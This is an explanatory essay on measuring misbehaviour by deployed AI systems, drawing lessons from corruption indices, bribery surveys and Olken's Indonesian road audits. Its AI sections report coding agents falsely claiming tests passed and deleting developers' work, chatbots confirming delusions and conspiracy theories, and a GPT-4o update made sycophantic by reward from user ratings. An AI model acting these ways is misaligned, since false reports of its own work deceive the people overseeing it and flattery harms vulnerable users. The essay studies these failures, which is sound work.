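# Measuring misbehaviour by deployed AI systems: lessons from corruption perception indices, experience surveys, case counts and audits

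## What each field is trying to count

Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain, as when a police officer takes money to drop a speeding ticket or a mayor bills the town for gravel that never arrives. The people involved usually keep quiet about it, so no country has a register that shows how much corruption occurs. For some thirty years researchers have estimated the amount by asking experts, surveying the public, counting convictions and sending engineers to dig up roads to check for missing materials.

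People who want to know how often AI systems misbehave after release have a similar problem and have turned to similar methods. These systems are mostly chatbots and agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands). A system misbehaves when its output or action breaks its developer's rules or goes against what its user evidently wanted. Deliberate misuse by people, such as a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters, needs a separate count.

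### Deciding what counts

The Basel Institute on Governance's *What is corruption* calls the usual definition of corruption, which covers only the abuse of public office, too narrow, since company executives and very rich people can abuse their influence as well. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which helps governments with crime statistics, considers any single definition inadequate for measurement. UNODC's *Statistical framework to measure corruption* (2023) starts from the offences in the UN's anti-corruption convention, among them bribery, embezzlement and money-laundering, and proposes 146 indicators. That seems sensible, because statisticians can count corruption only after someone has decided which acts it includes.

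Studies of AI misbehaviour also differ in what they count. For *Wink* (2026), Nanda, Maddila and colleagues at Meta read hundreds of coding-agent sessions that engineers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the faults into ignored instructions, unrequested changes, endless loops and repeated failures to use a tool properly. Language-model classifiers then found at least one of these faults in 29.2% of about 42,800 sessions sampled from everyday use. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a broader definition. It had a language model judge whether anything had gone wrong for the user in 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and reported a failure of some kind in 63%. The systems and the users differ too, so the gap between 29% and 63% has several causes, but counting more sessions would not make the two rates comparable, because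 an agent stuck in a loop and an answer that misses the point are different events.

### What the victim sees

The person who pays a bribe knows about it. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes a study in which observers dressed as truck drivers' assistants and rode with the drivers to and from the Indonesian province of Aceh. On just over 300 trips, they saw more than 6,000 illegal payments to police and weigh-station staff. The payments were mostly of fifty cents to a dollar, and sometimes a pack or two of cigarettes. Any of those drivers could have told an interviewer what he had paid.

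Embezzlement, the theft of public money or goods by the people in charge of them, differs in that its victims may not know about it. Olken and Pande also report on an Indonesian programme of subsidised rice, where a comparison of official records with a household survey left at least 18% of the rice unaccounted for. A family can't tell an interviewer about rice it never knew it was meant to receive, so the loss shows up only when someone compares two sets of figures.

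The same distinction applies to AI misbehaviour. A developer will find out, usually soon, if a coding agent deletes their files, but may never know if it reports an invented test result. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when the developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118 such episodes. Only 11 involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's version history and deleting the developer's uncommitted work. False reports by the agent about its own work were far more common, at 22.58% of episodes. In these, the agent announced that tests or a deployment had succeeded, and the next message showed otherwise.

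But those false reports are in the data only because a developer caught them. If nobody checked an invented result, nobody objected to it, and Tang and colleagues left such cases out by design. Their 22.58% is therefore a share of discovered misbehaviour and does not measure how much went undiscovered. Users have almost no way of discovering some kinds of misbehaviour. For example, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tracks a category in which a model falsely tells the user that it is working in the background.

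In Potts and Sudhof's sample, 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% were visible, through a complaint or a correction for example, and 9% were mixed. Silence is only weak evidence that the user missed the failure, though. The most frequent pattern was that the user left, and some surely left because they had noticed the failure. Most of the conversations contained a single user message, which leaves no room for a complaint, and among longer conversations the invisible share dropped to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. But this check used only single-message exchanges, in which no user could react, so almost any failure would have counted as invisible. Users probably notice well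 above 12% of failures, but conversation records alone aren't enough to determine the share.

### Five kinds of source

Olken's MIT lecture *Corruption* explains that researchers can't just ask people how corrupt they are. They have to measure corruption indirectly, and the methods for doing so fall into five groups, each with a rough counterpart for AI.

| Kind of source | Corruption | AI systems | Who decides that something happened |
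|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Perception index | User ratings, expert grades | Anyone with a view |
| Victims' accounts | Experience survey, complaint site | User reports | The person affected |
| Recorded cases | Convictions, news counts | Incident databases | A court, newspaper or editor |
| Audits | Physical audit | Sampled traffic | A checker who chose the sample |
| Tests | Undercover test | Red-teaming | A tester who staged the occasion |

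A perception index is a score based on what experts, business people or the public believe about a country. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, publishes the best-known one. An experience survey asks a representative sample of people whether a defined event, such as a request for a bribe, happened to them in a defined period. A complaint site collects accounts from anyone who chooses to write in, and user reports about AI are much more like these accounts than like a survey. Sampled traffic consists of real conversations that a checker picks, ideally at random, whether or not anyone complained. In red-teaming, testers give a model deliberately difficult or hostile prompts and record how often it fails. Deployment simulation, in which developers try a new model on realistic past conversations before release, is somewhere between an audit and a test.

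### From event to record

Recorded cases are the nearest thing either field has to a register, and they sit at the end of a chain:

recorded cases = exposure × true rate × share noticed × share reported × share accepted

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the event could have happened, such as contacts with officials or conversations with a model. The true rate is the share of those occasions on which it did happen. For a deployed AI system, this is the production rate, and it is the number most people want. The remaining terms describe whether an event that happened gets recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides that part more finely, into six filters. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise the AI's part in it. A record has to survive and reach a person who reports it. Then a database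 has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The shares of events that pass each filter multiply, so a very small share at any one filter is enough to leave the database almost empty.

In a hypothetical example, assistant A handles 1 billion sessions and misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000, or 100,000 in total. Assistant B handles 100 million sessions and misbehaves in 5 of every 10,000, or 50,000 in total. If users notice 10% of these misbehaviours and report 1% of what they notice, they file 100 reports about A and 50 about B. If an editor accepts half of the reports, the database records 50 cases against A and 25 against B. A has twice as many recorded cases, though B misbehaves five times as often per session.

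Dividing recorded cases by sessions would correct the ranking. A has 5 recorded cases per 100 million sessions and B has 25, which recovers the fivefold difference but not the true rates, since only one misbehaviour in 2,000 reached the database. The difference is recovered because the three shares are the same for both assistants and cancel out. If users noticed only 2% of B's misbehaviours, perhaps because B tends to invent results while A tends to delete files, B would have only 5 recorded cases per 100 million sessions, and the two assistants would look equally safe.

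Records are unlikely to capture an equal share of cases from every company or country. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that incident databases depend on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that the counts in its catalogue of AI agent failures depend on who publishes and do not estimate how common any failure is. Opinions also seem to confuse the number of cases with the rate. Donchev and Ujhelyi (2013), in *What Do Corruption Indices Measure?*, found that perception scores respond more to the absolute number of corrupt acts in a country than to the percentage of people affected, which makes large countries look worse than they are.

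Nigeria's national corruption surveys measure several of the steps between a bribe and a formal procedure. In 2019, 3.6% of people who had paid a bribe reported it to an official institution. In 2023, 8.6% did, according to the UN Information Service in Vienna (UNIS Vienna). Over the same years, the share of reports that led to a formal procedure rose from 16% to 45%, as Abeku noted in *UNODC reports 29% rise in complaints against Nigeria’s corrupt officials*. Together, these figures imply that a bribe-payer's chance of setting off a formal procedure rose nearly sevenfold, from about 0.6% to 3.9%. The estimated number of bribes fell by a quarter, from 117 million to 87 million, so anyone who used formal procedures to measure bribery would probably have concluded, wrongly, that it had risen sharply.

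BusinessDay, the Nigerian newspaper that reported the fall, attributed it to reduced contact with officials, meaning lower exposure. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *2023 Corruption in Nigeria*, the share of Nigerians who had any contact with a public official dropped from 63% in 2019 to 56% in 2023. That decline of one ninth can explain only part of the fall. Either the rate fell too, or the people who still dealt with officials did so less often.

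Mengesha and colleagues provide the closest thing to a full worked case for AI. They estimated how many conversations with American users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm involved a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. Their estimates were 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news stories, held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, only six of which described individual people. Exposure, meaning all conversations in which users sought that kind of support, rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The entries therefore rose sixfold and the estimated events by about two thirds, while the estimated rate fell from 60% to 33%.

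These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. OpenAI also measured its share of poor responses on conversations it classed as challenging, so the millions may well be too high. Even if they are a hundred times too high, that still leaves 40,000 conversations against 12 entries. Self-driving cars are the exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could divide incidents by miles driven. Nobody publishes a comparable measure of use for most chatbots.

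### Where the comparison fails

Corrupt officials hide what they do and choose where to hide it. In *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, Olken studied road-building in Indonesian villages and concluded that officials put their theft where villagers had the most trouble detecting it. Villagers were fairly good at spotting an inflated price for cement. They were much worse at spotting a bill for 1,000 cubic metres of rock when only 800 had arrived, and most of the theft took that form. Measuring corruption can therefore shift it into forms that the measurement misses.

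Most AI errors, such as looping or mistaking one kind of page layout for another, involve no choice to conceal anything. The most common cause that Tang and colleagues identified was failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received (36.49% of episodes), followed by ambiguous instructions (15.36%). This supports the point only modestly, because their scheme had no category for concealment, and the cause of 48% of false self-reports could not be determined from the log. Errors can also end up hidden without any intent to hide them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. In their data, coding errors shrank as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while false self-reports grew. If developers mostly fix the errors they can see, the errors left over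 will be the ones nobody sees.

The other difference is that bribes rarely leave records, which makes them harder to study than misbehaviour by AI systems. Olken and Pande's great exception is Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret-police chief of Peru under President Fujimori, who kept signed contracts from the judges, politicians and media owners he bribed, and videotapes of them taking the money. With AI systems, similar records exist by default. Meta's system stored each step its coding agents took, along with the commands and their results, so Nanda and colleagues could run their classifiers on a tenth of each day's sessions without waiting for anyone to complain. Such a log can expose an invented test result even when the user believed it, because it shows whether the test ran.

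However, the company owns the archive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and the firms that deploy their systems can collect comprehensive data on their own incidents, while outsiders can't analyse data that is kept internal. Logs also cover only the conversation, so they don't show the failure when a developer discards the agent's work without comment and writes the code by hand.

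## How well corruption scores built on opinion match experience

Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index uses the opinions of experts and business people to score each country's public sector from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). In the latest edition, for 2025, published in February 2026 (Transparency International, 2026), Denmark scored highest with 89, and South Sudan and Somalia scored lowest with 9 each, according to The Independent's *Survey says democracies' anti-corruption efforts are slipping*.

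Transparency International says on its FAQ page, *Corruption Perceptions Index*, that informed opinion generally correlates highly with citizens' own experience of bribery. This claim matters because investors, researchers and aid donors often treat the index's scores as measurements of corruption itself. Several researchers have tested the claim, and their results depend a lot on which countries they compared and what else they took into account.

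### How the index is made

Transparency International builds the index by combining existing ratings from other institutions, such as the World Bank, the World Economic Forum and the Economist Intelligence Unit. It doesn't interview anyone itself. The 2025 edition uses 13 sources from 12 institutions, according to Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025*.

The sources use different scales. The Economist Intelligence Unit's analysts give each country a whole number from 0 to 4, where 4 means very high corruption. Experts for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, give up to 10 points for very low corruption. Transparency International therefore converts every source to a common scale, with high numbers for clean countries:

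rescaled rating = 45 + 20 × (rating − source's average) ÷ source's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a source's ratings spread around their average. The source's average and standard deviation both come from a fixed baseline year, and 45 and 20 are the index's average and standard deviation in 2012. Suppose a source rates countries from 1 to 7, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A country rated 5.5 is one standard deviation above average, so it gets 45 + 20 = 65. If its scores from two other sources are 58 and 60, its final score is the average of the three, 61.

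The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) scores a country only if at least three sources cover it. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* warns readers not to assume that a missing country is free of corruption. The index dates from 1995, but its scores are comparable over time only from 2012, when the method changed, according to Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* (2025). Even between comparable years, a change of one or two points is unlikely to be statistically significant.

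Many of the raters assess a country's institutions rather than how often corruption happens. Bertelsmann's experts judge whether officials who abuse their positions face prosecution, and how well the government contains corruption. Economists at the African Development Bank assess whether the executive is accountable, whether citizens can get information, and whether narrow interests have captured the state. A country could therefore score badly because its courts are weak, even if its clerks seldom take bribes. By design, the index leaves out citizens' own experience, money-laundering and corruption in the private sector.

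Transparency International defends using opinion on the grounds that corruption cases surface only through scandals, investigations or prosecutions, and that no other indicator directly measures a country's whole level of corruption. Daniel Kaufmann, Aart Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced a similar index at the World Bank, gave much the same reason in 2004. This is a fair objection to counting convictions, which depend on the courts as much as on the crime. But if nothing else could measure corruption, nobody could show that opinion measures it well. Petty bribery can be measured another way, because people who pay small bribes know that they paid them. Researchers can therefore compare what experts believe about petty bribery with what residents report.

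### What experts guessed about eight African cities

Razafindrakoto and Roubaud (2006), in *Peut-on se fier aux bases de données internationales sur la Corruption*, compared experts' estimates of corruption with what people had reported in surveys. Between 2001 and 2003, national statistics offices surveyed 35,534 adults in the main cities of eight African countries. Interviewers asked whether each person had been a victim of corruption in the past year, meaning an illicit payment, in money or in kind, to a state official on duty. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud then asked about 350 researchers, aid workers, senior civil servants and politicians to each pick one of the countries and estimate what percentage of respondents had said yes.

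| Country | Residents who met corruption in the past year | Experts' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 8.2% | 53.4% |
| Benin | 8.7% | 53.7% |
| Togo | 9.6% | 59.2% |
| Mali | 10.1% | 49.1% |
| Senegal | 10.8% | 50.8% |
| Burkina Faso | 15.2% | 38.0% |
| Madagascar | 16.3% | 54.0% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 16.5% | 58.2% |
| Weighted average | 13.1% | 52.3% |

About 94% of the experts guessed too high. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud treat this fairly leniently, as the experts' way of saying that petty bribery is very common. That is true, since at 13% of residents a year, spread evenly, it would reach everyone in under eight years. Similar surveys in Peru and Ecuador found rates of 2% to 6%. If the experts had exaggerated by the same amount everywhere, their ranking of the countries would still have been right.

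The experts' guesses about corruption didn't match what residents reported, as Togo and Burkina Faso show. The experts guessed higher for Togo than for any other country, but its residents reported less corruption than average. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud suspect that Togo's authoritarian government and poor human rights record influenced how the experts saw everything else about the country. The experts' lowest guess was for Burkina Faso, where residents reported more corruption than average.

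People in Togo were probably not too frightened to admit to bribery. Fewer than 10% of them told the same interviewers that democracy worked well in their country, against an average of 61% across the eight cities, and frightened people would probably have been more careful about that question too. Some may still have been too shy to report payments they made themselves, even if they were happy to criticise the president. The interviewers tried to reduce that risk by asking whether people had been victims of corruption, whoever had suggested the payment.

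Across the eight countries, the correlation between experts' guesses and residents' experience was −0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. With so few countries, a single one can change the result substantially. Leaving out Burkina Faso raises the correlation to about 0.3, based on the figures in the table. The study therefore shows that experts' rankings can be badly wrong about particular countries, but not that they are worthless in general.

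The guesses did correlate with the World Bank's index, at −0.67 (negative because high scores on that index mean little corruption). This evidence is weaker than it looks, again because it covers only eight countries, but it suggests that experts share a picture of each country that has little to do with people's everyday dealings with government offices. The experts may have seen the published scores, but Razafindrakoto and Roubaud think it more likely that they all respond to a country's general reputation for democracy and economic management.

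Expertise improved the guesses surprisingly little. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud recruited their experts through professional networks, a newsletter and a website, and only 59% of the sample said they knew their chosen country well. Specialists in governance guessed about 6 percentage points lower than others, but people who knew the country well guessed about 6 points higher. Political views mattered about as much as expertise. Experts who wanted the state to withdraw from the economy overestimated corruption by about 6 points more than those who didn't. So did experts who overestimated how acceptable local people found bribery, which suggests that they were reasoning from a general theory of how African societies work.

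### Separating experience from reputation

Eight cities are too few to test a worldwide index, so Donchev and Ujhelyi looked at a larger set of countries. Their model is a single equation:

perception = b0 + b1 × experience + b2 × characteristics + error

The characteristics include a person's education or a country's wealth. If b1 is above zero and b2 is zero, perceptions depend only on experience, and rescaling them would give a measure of corruption. If b1 is close to zero, opinions hardly respond to experience. If b2 differs from zero, two countries with the same amount of bribery can get different scores because, for example, one is richer or more democratic.

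People don't have to be foolish for b1 to be small. Imagine someone who expects a country to have the level of corruption typical for its wealth and history, give or take some unknown amount. They then spend a year there, and whether an official asks them for a bribe depends largely on luck. In Donchev and Ujhelyi's model, the rational weight to put on that year is

b1 = V ÷ (V + N)

where V is the variance of the unknown amount (the square of its standard deviation) and N is the variance due to luck. If N is nine times V, then b1 is 0.1, and the other 0.9 of the weight falls on what the person already believed. A sensible observer with little experience will mostly repeat a country's reputation.

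Donchev and Ujhelyi measured experience with the International Crime Victims Survey, in which interviewers asked whether any official had asked for or expected a bribe in the past year. The share saying yes in 2000 ranged from 0.1% in the United Kingdom to 36% in Uganda. Across 43 countries, experience on its own accounted for 60% of the variation in the World Bank's index. This strong relationship gives Transparency International's claim some support.

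Controlling for wealth, religion, legal tradition, natural resources and political institutions nearly eliminated the relationship between experience of bribery and perceived corruption. Without these controls, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of people who had encountered bribery went with a rise of about 0.77 standard deviations in perceived corruption. The controls reduced this to about 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, with a margin of error reaching only a little over 0.2. Among countries with the same experience of bribery, those that were rich, had many Protestants or had a long democratic past were perceived as less corrupt.

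Latvia and Ukraine, for example, were next to each other in the ranking by experience, but Latvia was 15 places ahead in the World Bank's index. Latvia was richer, more Protestant and less dependent on exports of natural resources. Argentina and Colombia had neighbouring ranks in the index, although Argentina ranked 14 places cleaner by experience.

So corruption scores seem to depend heavily on reputation. But adding wealth to the equation creates a problem, because rich countries really do have less bribery. Wealth was the only characteristic that reliably predicted experience as well as perceptions. If the survey measures corruption imperfectly, or misses forms of it that also decline with wealth, some of the effect of real corruption will show up in the results as an effect of wealth. The true value of b1 could therefore be well above Donchev and Ujhelyi's estimate. The effect of religion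 is harder to explain this way, since Protestant countries got better scores without reporting reliably less bribery. Donchev and Ujhelyi say their data don't allow strong claims about causes.

After allowing for wealth and the other characteristics, they still found that large countries look worse because perceptions follow the absolute number of corrupt acts. They also found that perceptions respond less and less as corruption rises. In their simplest version, perceived corruption rose by about 0.17 standard deviations when the share of people who had met bribery rose from 1% to 2%, but by only about 0.03 when it rose from 20% to 21%. The pattern was weaker and less certain once they included the other characteristics. If it's right, the scores separate fairly clean countries from very clean ones better than they separate corrupt countries from very corrupt ones, although donors mostly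 want to compare the corrupt countries.

To test whether the raters know more about the kind of corruption that businesses meet, Donchev and Ujhelyi used a survey of 5,193 firms in 58 countries, in which executives estimated what percentage of revenue firms like theirs paid unofficially to officials. Much as before, firms' experience predicted the index well on its own but poorly once wealth and the other factors were included. Among firms that paid the same share of revenue in bribes, those with more than three competitors were about 15 percentage points more likely to call corruption a problem than similar firms with no competitors.

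Ordinary people's opinions were also only loosely related to their own experience. In 21 countries, interviewers asked about 12 kinds of official or employee, from members of parliament to doctors, and whether someone would probably have to pay each kind to get help they were entitled to. On average, 84% of people said yes for at least one kind, though only 18% had encountered bribery in the past year. Having encountered it added about one to the number of kinds, out of 12, for which people said yes.

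### Digging up roads in Java

Surveys of bribery still rely on what people say. Olken compared opinion with a physical measurement in 477 Indonesian villages that had each just built a road of rock, sand and gravel. A typical road cost about $8,800. A village committee received the money, bought the materials and hired the workers, then filed a report listing every price and quantity. The committee could steal by overstating prices or quantities, or by reporting wages it had not paid.

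To find out what each road had really cost, engineers dug ten holes, 40 centimetres square, at random places along it and measured the rock, sand and gravel that came out. Multiplying by the road's length and width gave the total quantities. Some material always disappears honestly, for instance when sand blows off the top of a truck, so Olken had four test roads built with known quantities and used them to correct for normal losses. For prices, surveyors collected three to five quotes for each material from suppliers and buyers in neighbouring villages and took the middle one. They also asked workers what they had earned and which jobs volunteers had done for free. Olken then calculated, for each village:

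missing expenditures = ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated spending)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the difference is roughly a percentage. A village that bills for 1,000 cubic metres of rock but lays only 800, without inflating the price, has missing expenditures of ln(1,000 ÷ 800), or about 0.22, on the rock. The average for all villages was 0.24, so reported spending was about 27% higher than the estimate. An error in the allowance for normal losses would change that average but barely affect the differences between villages, which are what Olken compared with opinion.

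Interviewers asked 3,691 villagers how likely it was that there was corruption in the road project, on a scale from "none" to "very high". They asked the same question about the village head and the president of Indonesia, among others. Because everyone was judging the same president, Olken could use the answers about her to adjust for how readily each person suspects corruption in general.

After Olken made this adjustment, villagers were more likely to suspect corruption where more money was missing, and they could distinguish corruption in the road project from corruption by the village head. But the relationship between suspicion and missing money was weak. Overall, 36% of villagers suspected corruption or refused to answer, and a villager whose road had average missing expenditures was only about 3 percentage points more likely to suspect corruption than one whose road had none. A given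 percentage increase in a person's years of education changed their answers at least twice as much as the same percentage increase in missing expenditures.

A weak relationship can also come from noisy measurement, so Olken split each village's holes and price quotes in half and used one half to correct for errors in the other. This strengthened the estimated relationship by less than a fifth. A better explanation is that officials stole in ways villagers were less likely to notice, as Section 1 described. If the village overstated prices by 10%, about 2 more villagers in every 100 became suspicious. If it overstated quantities by 10%, the increase was less than one in 100 and indistinguishable from zero. On average, prices weren't inflated at all, and practically all the missing money came from overstated quantities.

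What worries me most about these results is that opinion sometimes pointed the wrong way.

Ethnically diverse villages were perceived as more corrupt than other villages but were in fact less corrupt. Olken measured diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen villagers belong to different ethnic groups. From a village with no diversity to the most diverse village in the sample, perceived corruption rose by 0.65 to 1 standard deviation, while missing expenditures fell by about 0.73. A researcher studying the causes of corruption through opinion alone would have concluded that diversity makes it worse.

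The likely reason is that suspicion changes behaviour. In a 2006 version of the paper, Olken modelled this as a game between a village head, who decides whether to steal, and a villager, who decides whether to take the trouble to check. If the villager is certain that the head steals, the villager always checks and the head never steals, whereas certainty that the head is honest means the villager never checks and the head always steals. With smaller biases, too, extra suspicion reduces theft.

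Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In the more ethnically mixed villages, 36% of people said they trusted their neighbours, against 52% elsewhere, and attendance at the meetings where officials accounted for the money was 22% higher. But only 9% of the villages had more than a trivial ethnic mix, so the finding rests on about 40 villages, and Olken calls the explanation suggestive.

### The case for the indices

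The best evidence for perception measures comes from Europe. Charron (2015), in *Do corruption measures have a perception problem*, surveyed 85,000 people in 24 countries and compared their experience of corruption with their perceptions of it and with experts' ratings. All three agreed closely, and outside factors had little influence on perceptions. Charron concluded that critics, who had mostly studied developing countries, had perhaps overstated the flaws of perception measures.

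Kaufmann and Kraay replied to their critics that the World Bank's indicators are unlikely to favour the views of business or to reflect the raters' politics, according to Donchev and Ujhelyi. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud describe how Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi tested for political bias. They used a survey of business people as a neutral reference and checked whether each rating institution ranked right-wing governments higher than the survey did. Only the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, did so consistently, and by a modest amount. They also tested for a halo effect, in which raters think better of a country because its economy is doing well, and found little sign of one overall.

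Razafindrakoto and Roubaud aren't convinced by the test for political bias because it used a survey of business people as its neutral reference, and business people tend to be more conservative than their fellow citizens. The test also included none of the eight African countries. The experts in their own study did show a political bias. Both findings could be correct, since a bias can be small on average worldwide but large for a few poor countries that few people know well.

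Kaufmann and Kraay were also frank about how imprecise their scores were, and were among the first to criticise how donors used them. The Millennium Challenge Account, an American aid programme, required countries to score above the median on the World Bank's corruption indicator. Of the 74 countries eligible in its first year, 46 had scores too uncertain to place them above or below the median with 90% confidence.

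The most important defence of opinion-based scores is that household surveys miss corruption at the top. Households in Lomé can't report on a minister's share of a port contract. The Togo experts were wrong about petty bribery, the subject Razafindrakoto and Roubaud asked about, but a low overall score for Togo could still have been right if its leaders were stealing on a large scale. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud accept this and say their results don't directly invalidate the World Bank's index, which covers every form of corruption.

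This defence weakens Transparency International's justification for averaging its 13 sources, which is that they all capture the same underlying thing. If petty bribery and high-level corruption can move separately, a single score for both is hard to interpret, and two countries with 40 points may have quite different problems. The indices might still be right about high-level corruption, but the data in these studies can't show whether they are.

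### When opinion tracks reality

Scores built on opinion match experience best when the differences between places are large. In Donchev and Ujhelyi's 43 countries, the share of people who had encountered bribery ranged from almost nothing to more than a third, and a ranking by opinion would have put most countries in roughly the right part of that range. In the eight African cities, the share ranged only from 8% to 17%, and the experts' ranking was no help in ordering them. It is reasonable to trust a 50-point gap between two countries on the Corruption Perceptions Index, but much less so a five-point gap.

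Ratings are also more reliable when raters can see what they are rating and have something to compare it with. Javanese villagers knew the market price of sand and gravel but couldn't tell how much lay under the road surface. Similarly, experts who rarely queue at a government office in Niamey see little of the petty bribery there, so they rely on the country's reputation. Comparisons are therefore safer between countries of similar size, wealth and political standing, where reputation is less likely to mislead raters.

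Opinion tracks changes in corruption poorly, even where it gets the general level right. When the threat of a government audit reduced missing expenditures in Olken's villages, villagers' opinions hardly reflected the improvement. In Madagascar's capital, household surveys found that petty corruption fell continuously from 1995 to 2001, but the public was convinced it was rising. Razafindrakoto and Roubaud count that belief among the reasons for the uprising that brought down the government.

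## What ratings and opinions of AI systems record

Experts who estimate bribery in a distant city have to rely largely on its reputation. Users who give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have at least just read it, so their ratings should be among the best-informed opinions about AI. Specialists who grade AI companies, and members of the public who answer polls about them, judge from less direct evidence.

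### Ratings of potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings with a separate judgement of what had happened in the conversation. Most of the work was done at Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The study looked for conversations that could "disempower" a user, meaning that the user comes to hold false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their values. A transcript seldom shows a person's true values, so the study mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user.

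The sample was 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations, using a tool called Clio. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as pure coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described the behaviour it found. Clio then grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers read summaries of the groups. In one group, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude repeatedly told them they were right.

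Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

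At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

These rates are approximate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the results as precise. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a "moderate" rating for a severe case counts as agreement. The first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

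To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. This was consistent across topics and all three kinds of distortion, so low approval would have been a poor way to find these conversations.

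Part of this result is unsurprising. The definitions for value judgements and actions depend largely on what the user does, and a user who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner and gets one has received what they wanted. Asking for the message may be unwise, but the model hasn't necessarily misbehaved by writing it. The high ratings for distorted beliefs are more troubling, because a chatbot that confirms a delusion has failed even if the user is pleased. People tend to like being told what they want to hear, and this kind of sycophancy was the most common way Claude distorted beliefs.

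Approval fell below average when conversations contained signs that users had taken actions or made value judgements that didn't fit their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, and appeared to act on them, still gave above-average ratings. Some of them had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed.

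The low ratings and the signs of harm are partly the same evidence, so their agreement doesn't show that ratings become reliable once users have seen the consequences. The classifiers recognised many of the regretted actions because the user expressed regret in the conversation, and a user who is sorry enough to write that is likely to click thumbs-down as well. The data omit people who sent a damaging message and never returned to complain, and people who still think their message was a good idea. Users mark down the harm they can see, much as the Javanese villagers noticed inflated prices but not missing gravel.

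Rating is also voluntary, and people tend to rate conversations that are very good or very bad, so trends in rated conversations are hard to interpret. In the second sample, the share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become worse, or users more willing to discuss personal problems. But the share could also rise just because Claude made fewer ordinary mistakes. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 20 (2%) have this potential. If they then rate 200 fewer because a better model makes fewer simple errors, the same 20 conversations make up 2.5% of the remaining 800. Sharma and colleagues found that the share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't be the whole explanation, but they couldn't distinguish between the other explanations.

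### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. If users' approval is one of the signals, training reinforces flattery and anything else that pleases users, along with good answers.

This seems to have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal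 that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's standard evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The only warning came from some of the expert testers, staff who talk to each new model at length before launch. They said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

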